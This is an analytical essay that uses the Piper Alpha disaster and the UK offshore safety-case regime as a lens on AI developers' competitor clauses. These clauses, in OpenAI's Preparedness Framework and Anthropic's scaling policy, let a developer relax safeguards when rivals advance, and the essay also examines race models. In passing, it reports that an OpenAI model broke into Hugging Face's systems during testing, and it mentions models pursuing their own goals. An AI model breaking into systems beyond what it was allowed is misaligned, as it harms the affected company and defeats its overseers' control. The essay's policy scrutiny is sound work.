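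At about 9.45 that evening the other condensate pump failed. The operators needed a working pump to keep the platform producing, and they knew only of the permit for the pump repair. They had the first pump put back into service and started it. Condensate leaked past the blank and ignited.

The explosion broke oil pipes and knocked out the platform's communications. The fire pumps did not start automatically because staff had switched them to manual to protect the divers in the water, and nobody could get through the fire to reach the pumps. One safety precaution had caused another to fail, and production had little to do with it. Water might not have helped much, since tests in May had found about half the sprinkler heads in that part of the platform blocked.

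Meanwhile, neighbouring platforms kept pumping for 30 to 60 minutes before they shut down. Their managers knew something was wrong on Piper Alpha but not how bad it was, and assumed someone would tell them to stop if necessary. In Whyte's harsher account, the Tartan platform raised its production to full pipeline pressure before it stopped, and the manager of Claymore, which Occidental also operated, waited more than an hour for instructions from headquarters.

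The gas pipelines then burst one after another. The Loss Prevention Bulletin, a chemical engineering journal, puts the rupture of the Tartan line at about 10.20, the line from the Frigg field at 10.50 and the Claymore line at 11.20. An earlier shutdown would have reduced the oil feeding the fire and perhaps delayed these ruptures, but it would not have emptied the gas lines, which took several days to depressurise. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, as did two rescuers. Smoke killed 81 of them in the crew quarters, where they had been trained to wait.

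The delay on the other platforms doesn't prove that anyone put profit before lives. Their managers had never been trained for an emergency on a neighbouring platform, and the explosion had cut them off from the people who knew most about it. But they felt they needed an instruction to stop production, though not to continue it. Under such an arrangement, oil keeps flowing when managers are confused, even if nobody is being greedy.

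### What Lord Cullen found

The government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry. His two-volume report, *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990), could identify the leaking blank only as the most likely cause, because most of the physical evidence was at the bottom of the sea. It was much more definite about the failings of Occidental's management. Workers had often ignored the permit procedure, leaving out signatures and gas test results, and the company had not trained them properly to use it, as the Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported. Senior managers had heard of few problems and assumed there were none.

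Occidental had also been warned. In September 1987 a worker named Frank Sutherland died on Piper Alpha in an accident caused partly by a fault in the same permit system. Occidental pleaded guilty over his death but made no substantial improvement to the system. About a year before the disaster, an engineering report warned the company that a large gas fire could make it hard to evacuate the platform. Managers thought such a fire too unlikely to worry about. In a 2018 speech, Cullen remarked on how often signs of danger had preceded major accidents. The trade news site Energy Voice quotes him as naming "a failure to give priority to safety" as one of the factors.

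Cullen was almost as critical of the ministry's inspectors. One of them visited in June 1988, partly to follow up Sutherland's death, and had ten hours to inspect the whole platform. He reported that Occidental seemed to have learned its lessons, and he did not examine the water system or the lifeboat drills. Cullen judged the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use", and partly blamed persistent understaffing and poor guidance.

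Cullen apparently did not blame the Department of Energy's poor safety inspections on its interest in oil. Whyte reads his report as saying that the department could not regulate safety well because it was also encouraging extraction. But Wakeham told the Commons that Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production before safety, and had recommended HSE as the regulator only "on balance". Wakeham was defending his own department, but he published the report the same day, so any member of Parliament could have checked his account against it. His version is probably more accurate. If so, the link between the department's double role and its poor inspections is the critics' inference, not a finding of the inquiry.

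### What the critics inferred

Charles Woolfson, John Foster and Matthias Beck went much further in *Paying for the Piper* (1996). As Whyte summarises them, they argued that Britain had let American companies extract oil as fast as they liked and run their platforms in an authoritarian, anti-union style, and that Piper Alpha was "an inevitable outcome". Most of the people on Piper Alpha worked for contractors and had little protection if they complained.

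Their explanation accounts for some things that a list of Occidental's mistakes does not. Two workers complained of a smell of gas on the day of the disaster, and managers had not acted on earlier reports of leaks. Whyte adds that offshore workers had thought several other platforms more likely to have a major accident, so it is difficult to treat Occidental as a rogue company in a well-run industry. But "inevitable" is too strong, because those other platforms had similar owners, contracts and cost cuts and did not blow up. Such pressures may have made a disaster somewhere in the North Sea much more likely without making this one certain.

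Whyte also raises the possibility that managers ordered the restart knowing that the valve was missing. He asks why, if they believed the maintenance was complete, they had not already started the pump. They had no need to, because it was a spare and the other pump was running. His better evidence is that some senior offshore managers told the inquiry they might have tried such a restart if the alternative was a complete shutdown. This alarming admission supports the claim that managers were reluctant to stop production, but it isn't evidence that anyone on Piper Alpha knew about the valve that night.

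The evidence for the override claim is mixed. Occidental's staff regularly broke its rule about permits, but the inquiry's records suggest that habit and lax supervision were at least as much to blame as the need for oil. The evidence for the bias claim is stronger, because managers who had a platform to keep running repeatedly chose the reassuring interpretation of a fire risk, a faulty permit system and a lack of bad news.

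### The safety case

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all on the day it published his report. The main one was to require every operator to write a safety case, a documented argument that its installation is safe, and submit it to a single regulator within the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE took over from the ministry in 1991. The safety case regulations came into force on 31 May 1993, almost five years after the disaster, according to HSE's evaluation of the new rules.

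In a safety case the operator identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident, explains how it controls them, and shows that people could shelter from a fire and then escape. It must also describe its safety management system and audit whether staff follow it. HSE checks the company's audits and examines the case, which it can refuse to accept. A new installation can't start work until HSE has accepted its case. Piper Alpha's managers knew that a large gas fire could destroy the unprotected steel within 10 to 15 minutes. Under the new rules Occidental would have had to tell a regulator about that problem and explain how more than 200 people would get off in time.

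Wakeham presented all this as a continuation of the Robens report. He told the Commons that detailed rules for every situation would be impossible to write and would obstruct better technology (Hansard, 1991). The operator still chose its own precautions, as Robens had wanted, but it now had to persuade an outsider before it could operate. This is known as enforced self-regulation, in which a firm writes its own rules and a public authority approves them and punishes breaches.

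Steinzor, an American law professor, advised the United States not to copy the system after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Her most convincing objection is to its secrecy. Only the company, its consultants, the regulator and sometimes a workers' representative may see a complete safety case, so journalists, insurers and rival experts can't check it for flaws. She also doubts that a document of several hundred pages, full of specialists' risk calculations, does much for the safety culture of people on a rig. And she cites HSE's own study from 2005, twelve years after the regulations came into force, which found alarming neglect of the equipment that keeps platforms safe.

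Some of her other points are weaker. She objects that British guidance tolerates a risk of death of one in 1,000 per worker per year. This limit is very lax, but operators must also reduce risks below it as far as is reasonably practicable. In practice the risk has been much lower. WiredGov's *Offshore Major and Fatal Injuries Up in 2001/2* gives a death rate of 12.9 per 100,000, about an eighth of the limit. Steinzor also says that operators need spend no more than about $1.5 million to save a life, but the guidance she describes multiplies a value of £1 million by six. She asks how BP could have failed so badly in the Gulf of Mexico after long experience with safety cases in the North Sea. One possible answer is that American regulators did not require a safety case there. If so, BP's failure is an argument for outside control.

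### Whether offshore work became safer

Defenders of the system emphasise major accidents, which Cullen designed it to prevent. Kemp and Acheampong (2020), in *Economic and Policy Perspectives in Health, Safety and Environment*, treat the British sector as an example of best practice and say that the industry's record has improved significantly. Oil companies have helped to pay for the research programme behind the paper, though its authors take sole responsibility for their conclusions. In a related study of escapes of oil and gas, Acheampong and colleagues credit both the companies and the regulator with a commitment to reducing major hazards. Such escapes are a sensible measure because one began the Piper Alpha disaster and they happen often enough to track, whereas disasters are so rare that a few decades without one don't prove much.

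Even The Independent's critical 1993 article *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea* called Cullen's report a turning point for an industry that oil companies had run "virtually on their own terms". Some in the industry took a similar view. In the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Assess Cullen Report's Fallout*, a London merchant banker said that the emphasis had moved from getting platforms into production to maintaining them properly.

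The critics rely more on injuries. Whyte reports figures from Woolfson, Foster and Beck, who found that deaths and serious injuries together averaged 283 per 100,000 workers a year in 1980–84 and 363 in 1985–93. They linked the rise to budget cuts after the oil price fell. Whyte does not say whether the later figure includes the Piper Alpha casualties. If it does, the 167 deaths, in a workforce of about 30,000, would add roughly 60 to the nine-year average and account for most of the increase.

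Their other comparison leaves the disaster out. Among three high-risk groups of workers, the rate averaged 280 in the five years before Piper Alpha and 293 in the five years after it. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it isn't an improvement. The comparison comes too early to test safety cases, because almost all of the second period had passed before the regulations came into force. WiredGov's figures for the three years from 1999/2000 give combined rates of 289, 240 and 250. Changes in reporting and in estimates of the workforce make comparison with the earlier rates rough, but serious injuries seem to have fallen only modestly, if at all. HSE began a special programme on deck and drilling work in 2003 because it considered the accident figures there unacceptable.

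Whyte thinks this happened because cost pressure returned. HSE estimated that Cullen's reforms would cost £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion, and the companies estimated £5 billion. The industry launched a joint programme to cut costs in 1993, the year the safety case regulations came into force, and its targets soon included halving operating costs within two to three years. From interviews with workers, managers and inspectors, Whyte concluded that HSE had failed to prevent a gradual deterioration in the new regime. Interviews are a good way to find out whether people feel able to raise a problem or whether maintenance is getting worse, but not to measure how many injuries resulted.

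Deaths fell much more clearly than injuries. Carson's ratio implies that about 200 in every 100,000 offshore workers died each year at the time of his research. The 15 deaths in 1982 were about 50 per 100,000, if the workforce was already near 30,000, and by 2000 the rate was between 10 and 13. These figures are very rough and may not all cover the same activities, but they suggest that the risk fell by about three-quarters before Piper Alpha, under the ministry that Carson criticised, and by a similar proportion afterwards. The disaster alone killed more than 500 in every 100,000 offshore workers in 1988, so the earlier fall in ordinary deaths did not show that a catastrophe was becoming less likely.

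## Clauses that let a developer relax safeguards when rivals advance

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published competitor clauses, which make a company's safeguards depend on what rival developers do. In contrast, section 2 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 contains no exception for a firm whose competitors leave their machines unguarded. Similarly, after the Piper Alpha disaster, an oil company had to justify the precautions on its own platform, whatever precautions other operators took.

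Competitor clauses also make it harder to prove that profit overrides safety. A company that lowers its safeguards under such a clause has followed its own policy, even if it lowered them because a rival was winning its customers.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety framework, covers three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each field has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

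Section 4.3 applies when another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that field, on three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
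- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back this up.

A rival's careless release of a model that helps with biological weapons would therefore not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks.

The third condition does little to restrain OpenAI if the rival has no safeguards, because almost anything OpenAI keeps will be more protective. Most of the restraint then has to come from the first condition, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate appoints the group, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. No outsider has to agree, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether the public acknowledgement must come before the change takes effect.

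Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Under section 4.2, the advisory group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It could therefore accept a weaker safeguard because a rival's model already poses the same danger, without anyone invoking section 4.3 or meeting its conditions. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but may summarise or redact it.

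A rival's release should not, however, change whether OpenAI's model counts as dangerous. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and that baseline stays the same no matter how many dangerous models other companies release.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the new version had "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of one line, in which OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Those who responded included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. The full clause is narrower than this line, which on its own sounds like general permission to match rivals' lower standards, but its conditions depend heavily on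 OpenAI's own judgment.

### The rewrite OpenAI promised

In August 2026 OpenAI found that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Another of its models had recently broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI thought its safety framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI put this more mildly in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), saying it would "evolve" the framework and bring together its safeguards for training and release.

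No new version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so section 4.3 apparently still stands as OpenAI wrote it in April 2025. The August announcement did not mention the clause. The changes it described all made the safeguards stricter. One was monitoring that added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 3 September 2026 it released Astra, which *Safety overview* (2026) described as the first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. The 2025 statement was not a promise, but readers could reasonably have expected to see the rules for Critical models before one went on sale.

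OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It requires the company to hold back a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until further measures reduce that risk, with no exception for a rival's behaviour. It also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. If OpenAI used section 4.3, it would presumably have to show that the weaker safeguards still satisfied this second framework. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable under this framework too, and its analysis may draw on "insights from other deployed models".

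### Anthropic's wording from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. Ordinary commercial competition would not have qualified. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

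A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. The exception now applied if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, on the grounds that it would add little to the risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the American government to regulate.

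Few readers are likely to have noticed this clause. On the first page of the same document, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic kept that sentence in version 2.2 (May 2025), the last version before the rewrite.

Version 3.0 dropped the general commitment in February 2026. Anthropic explained that the old policy had committed it to keeping absolute risk, the total risk a model poses with its safeguards in place, at an acceptable level "without regard to" what other developers did. This is a fair description of the main text, but it leaves out the footnote, which already made an exception for careless rivals. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would no longer require stronger safeguards for future models as a rule, but only in certain circumstances.

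The new policy has two lists of safeguards for each capability threshold. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the second contains what it thinks the whole industry should do. Safeguards that appear only on the second list are now conditional on what rivals do.

For models that could help design novel biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures, over a wider range of uses. It thinks the industry should go further and stop even well-funded attackers from stealing a model or tricking it into helping. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic's plan includes ambitious security research, records of all important development work and tests of the model's behaviour. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that neither the most capable states nor a malicious insider,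 including the chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

### Three scenarios in the current policy

Appendix A of version 3.4, in force since July 2026, sets out three situations in which Anthropic ties its conduct to its competitors'. Two concern only "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and research done by AI plausibly explains the increase.

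If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if it has not contained the risk.

Another duty applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such models, or about to have them, can contain the risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed their level of protection, and delay until it does. The duty does not apply if even one of these competitors cannot contain the risk.

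The remaining scenario covers models of any ability. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a serious effort to match it, but it does not have to delay anything while it does so.

None of these scenarios covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay in that case, although competitive pressure would probably be at its strongest. Anthropic would still have to carry out its own plan and publish its assessment of the risk. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. In its April 2026 notes on version 3.1, Anthropic explained that it had always been free to do this and was only clarifying the point. Cautious managers could use that freedom, but it would not require less cautious ones to pause.

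The first two scenarios may already matter, given what Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 about its AI-research threshold. Whether they require anything depends on evidence about other companies' unreleased models, and Anthropic will often lack that evidence. Anthropic acknowledges this in the appendix and expects to rely on its best judgment in many cases.

### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

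Anthropic can justify going ahead partly by the small marginal risk it adds, even if it concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry. In that case, its Risk Report must also cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its assessment, what benefits come from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

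Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if marginal risk played "a major role" in the decision. This is a real check that OpenAI's clause lacks, because OpenAI can act without its board's approval, although the board can reverse the decision.

The check has two weak points. Anthropic does not say who decides whether a role was major, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are the obvious people to decide. The timing is also unclear, because Anthropic does not issue a Risk Report with each new model. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, but the approval rule mentions only the Risk Report.

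| | OpenAI, section 4.3 | Anthropic, Appendix A | Anthropic, marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic has a clear lead, all relevant rivals are careful, or a rival has a better safeguard | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic cites rivals to justify going ahead |
| Effect | May lower safeguards in that field, but not to the rival's level | Must delay in the first two cases, and make an effort to improve in the third | May go ahead |
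| Who decides | Chief executive; the board can reverse | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust must also approve if the argument played a major role |
| Disclosure | The change, and information comparing safeguards | No separate announcement, but Risk Reports describe safeguards | Four further subjects in the Risk Report |

Other companies have taken rivals into account in less detail. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it did not list conditions like OpenAI's. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, reserved its most serious rating for models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. On a literal reading, Meta would not need a competitor clause, because its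 model would no longer be unique once a rival had released an equally dangerous one. OpenAI's framework uses a fixed baseline of 2021, so a rival's release would not change a model's rating in this way.

### Lowering, matching, revising and breaking

A company's safeguards can fall short of its earlier promises for several reasons, and critics need to know which one applies. OpenAI's section 4.3 lets the company lower its safeguards, whereas Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors can only raise them. It would therefore be wrong to call both clauses a "race to the bottom", although Anthropic can easily escape its duty if one competitor is careless.

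Companies can also revise their policies, usually without having to confirm that a competitor has done anything. OpenAI did this in the same update that introduced section 4.3, when it removed political persuasion from the risks its framework covers and said it would deal with it through other policies.

A revision can also change when safeguards apply. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" expert teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By version 3.4, a model had to be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, but the damage only had to be comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic said the change matched the threat better. Because one condition became harder to meet and the other easier, the wording alone doesn't show whether the policy became more lenient.

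In a breach, by contrast, the company acts against the rule in force at the time, but breaches can be hard to identify. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, and some training and testing of Astra continued afterwards under stricter controls. If "might be" was enough to trigger the rule, critics could ask which safeguards OpenAI had specified by then, and where. OpenAI could answer that it did not formally reach its conclusion until about 1 September, when it also described the safeguards. Because the public record doesn't show whether OpenAI breached the rule, the case is too uncertain to support the override claim.

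### A rival's release, worked through both policies

Suppose a rival publishes a model that can guide someone with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon. Anyone can download it, and it refuses nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a model of similar ability, protected by classifiers that sometimes block legitimate biologists. Those biologists have begun to switch to the rival's model.

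OpenAI would first test the rival's model to confirm that it had crossed the High threshold. This would be fairly easy with a model anyone can download, but much harder with one that stayed on the rival's servers. OpenAI could then consider removing its biology and chemistry classifiers, but no others.

The decision would depend on whether removing the classifiers meaningfully increased the overall risk. The argument for removing them is that an attacker can already download the rival's model. But OpenAI's model might be more accurate, easier to use or familiar to far more people, and two models can both be High without being equally helpful to an attacker. A careful assessment could easily find that the classifiers still prevented some attacks, but commercial pressure could bias the result if the assessment was hurried and considered only that both models had crossed the same threshold.

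If OpenAI decided that relaxing its safeguards would hardly change the risk, it would have to announce the decision and remain more protective than the rival. Training its model to refuse some dangerous requests would probably be enough to stay more protective, since the rival's model refuses none. The chief executive could approve all this, but the board could reverse the decision.

Anthropic's policy is the stricter of the two on this question. It commits Anthropic to keeping the ASL-3 protections, with no exception for what competitors do, so Anthropic could not remove its classifiers without first changing the policy. A change requires the board's approval, in consultation with the trust, and Anthropic would have to publish the new version by the date it took effect.

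The comparison changes if the rival's model can automate AI research and Anthropic is about to finish one like it. In that case, Anthropic no longer has a clear lead and not all its competitors are careful, so neither duty to delay applies. Anthropic could go ahead with the safeguards in its own plan and explain why in a Risk Report. If the explanation relied heavily on the rival's model, the board and the trust would have to approve the report.

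Under OpenAI's rules, a model that can fully automate AI research is Critical, so OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI might use Section 4.3, which also covers Critical models, to relax that requirement, but it would have to do so openly and meet the three conditions. Anthropic, by contrast, would not need to relax anything, because its stronger safeguards would never have become compulsory.

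### Whether anyone has used a clause

No company is known to have invoked its competitor clause. OpenAI had an obvious occasion to do so with Astra, because stricter safeguards had delayed parts of the model's development and release. But *Path to Astra* (2026) justified the release by the ordinary test, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and did not refer to rivals. OpenAI had also strengthened its safeguards in at least one respect. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

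Anthropic still said in July 2026 that the situation it feared, where a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

This is decent evidence that the clauses have not yet done direct harm. The evidence is stronger for OpenAI's section 4.3, which requires a public statement, than for the advisory group's routine use of baseline risk, which does not require one. Anthropic's 2026 change leaves little to detect, because a company does not need to invoke a clause to forgo a safeguard it never promised.

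### How people received version 3.0

Critics called version 3.0 a broken promise. Anthropic had expected to disappoint some people and gave its reasons at length.

According to Anthropic, the old policy had worked only in part. It had led the company's staff to build better safeguards, and the ASL-3 measures had been put in place in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. But tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Without clear results, it was hard to persuade anyone else to act, and the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND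 judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Unclear test results explain why Anthropic could not convince others, but they are a poor reason for giving up its own commitment, since it had handled unclear cases by adopting the safeguards anyway. A better reason for change is that the strongest safeguards were impossible to achieve. Yet the old policy required a pause in that situation, and critics can fairly say that the promise was made for exactly this case. Anthropic answers that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, an argument that needs separate examination.

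Anthropic had always described the policy as open to revision, and had warned in the 2024 footnote that it might lower its requirements. It announced the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, and it rejected the less honest option of defining the higher safeguards so weakly that it could easily meet them. "Broken promise" is therefore too strong a term for what happened if it means that Anthropic breached the policy in force, though it is reasonable if it means that people who had relied on the commitment no longer have it.

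Anthropic does not seem to have introduced version 3.0 to avoid the old policy's main new requirement at the AI-research threshold, a written case explaining the risks of a model pursuing its own goals and how Anthropic had reduced them. It had already published a report of that kind for Claude Opus 4.6. The timing still invites suspicion, because version 3.0 came two weeks after Anthropic admitted how subjective its verdict on Opus 4.6 had been. The old policy's safeguards for more advanced models might have been a greater burden, but Anthropic had left them largely undefined, so nobody can say exactly what it avoided.

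The main reservation in GovAI's mixed verdict was that Anthropic still judges its own progress. Version 3.2, which came two months after the rewrite, partly addressed this by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The reviewers can publish their disagreement with Anthropic's conclusions, but they cannot stop the company from releasing a model.

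## The argument that a careful developer must keep pace

Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause mainly on the grounds that one careful developer stopping alone could make the world less safe. If others carried on without strong protections, it argues, the least careful developers "would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument goes further than the usual complaint from firms under production pressure that safety costs too much, because it treats speed itself as a safety measure.

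As premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. If one careful developer slows down, its rivals will not.
2. A developer that slows down loses influence over the industry and the means to do safety research.
3. A careful developer at the frontier lowers the total risk from AI, even counting the risk from its own models and the extra competition it creates.
4. A careful developer should therefore match its rivals' pace.

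### Two developers in a race

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the industry's position to a game in which each side gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither acted selfishly. In an invented example, two developers are trying to build a very powerful AI. The winner earns 10, the loser earns 4, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. If both hold back, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 7. If only one races, it is certain to beat the other but creates a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If both race, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent.

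| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 7, B 7 | A 3.6, B 9 |
| A races | A 9, B 3.6 | A 5.6, B 5.6 |

Racing is better for A whether B holds back (9 instead of 7) or races (5.6 instead of 3.6), and the same is true for B. So both race, and each can expect only 5.6, instead of the 7 each would get if both held back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar table to set out the case for racing and then rejects it, partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

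The table explains why a company that wants to make money won't slow down alone, but it doesn't support the claim that slowing down alone makes the world less safe. When A holds back and B races, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, half the chance when both race. Anthropic's conclusion requires the opposite, that a careful developer makes disaster less likely by being in the race, and a prisoner's dilemma doesn't imply that.

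The incentive to race also depends on how likely disaster is. If the chance is 40 per cent with one racer and 50 per cent with two, a developer that races alone can expect 6, less than the 7 it would get if both held back. But if its rival is racing, joining in is better than holding back (3.5 against 2.4). Each developer should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. If the chances are instead 50 and 75 per cent, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

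In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found the same three outcomes in a more realistic model. Two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and more likely as the gap grows. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits for that research, or its rival, to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can sustain itself. Firms that care only about profit can therefore show restraint, but only if they recognise the danger. Executives who think disaster unlikely would race as if the danger were low, even if they were wrong.

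### How a lead affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, which concerns how much care a developer will give up to win. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which is safe with probability s. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

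Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d and chooses a safety level s. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level slightly more than d below the leader's, which gives it a payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever s is greater than d/e, so the leader must keep its safety level at or below d/e to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, that limit falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

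The argument for keeping pace is weaker when a careless developer is in front, because a careful rival that catches up gives the leader a reason to take even less care. If the careful developer is ahead, a longer lead gives it more time for precautions. But it has to use that time to take them, as Anthropic promises to do if it has a highly capable model and no competitor is close.

The two models differ on whether developers should know how far their rivals have got. *Racing to the precipice* concludes that knowing this increases the danger, as do more teams and greater enmity between them. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. The difference probably comes from timing. Teams in the older model choose their safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only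 tempt them to cut corners. Firms in the newer model can speed up in response when a rival does, which discourages the rival from trying. AI companies make such decisions repeatedly, so the newer model seems closer to their situation.

### Whether rivals would slow down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides the best quantitative support for the claim that rivals would carry on. Gan, an economist, models three developers that divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. When they compete, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 6 per cent.

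If one developer slows down slightly in this model, the others don't change their speed. If it slows down a lot, they slow down too, but by less. If the prize for winning were smaller compared with what every survivor earns anyway, they would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. One developer's restraint therefore achieves much less than a common rule, though it still achieves something.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of competition so that developers would choose to race at that speed.

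*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model. In it, a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally, so it doesn't affect how each player compares going first with going second, and they race however terrible it would be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the catastrophe does affect the decision, because a leader that waits makes it less likely. Whether a shared danger restrains anyone seems to depend on whether one developer's waiting reduces the danger or just lets a rival take the lead.

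*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) provides some evidence about how people behave in such races. It describes a game in which a company that develops unsafely advances 1.5 steps in a round instead of 1 and always earns more in that round, but builds up a risk of a later setback. AI models playing the game adopted extreme strategies, while human players varied more. Players in a game don't answer to investors as executives do, so this is only a small reason to doubt that everyone races when the incentives favour it.

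Rivals probably won't slow down when one developer simply stops and hopes they will follow, but that claim is less convincing when the developer offers to slow down if others do too. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, so executives who keep insisting that their rivals will never slow down may help make it true.

### What the careful developer would lose

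A developer that falls behind loses customers and the money they bring in for research. Some of its best staff may leave for a company with better models. Its safety researchers can no longer study the newest kinds of failure first-hand, and officials may stop asking for its advice. These effects are plausible, and they would be worse for a company that sold only access to its best model.

How much a developer loses depends on how far behind it falls. If competition is as strong as Gan assumes, falling one year behind two evenly matched rivals would cut a developer's chance of winning the commercial prize from a third to about 17 per cent. If it were three months behind, its chance would still be about 29 per cent. A company can do useful safety research without being first, so the likely losses are a reason to stay fairly close to the frontier rather than to match every advance.

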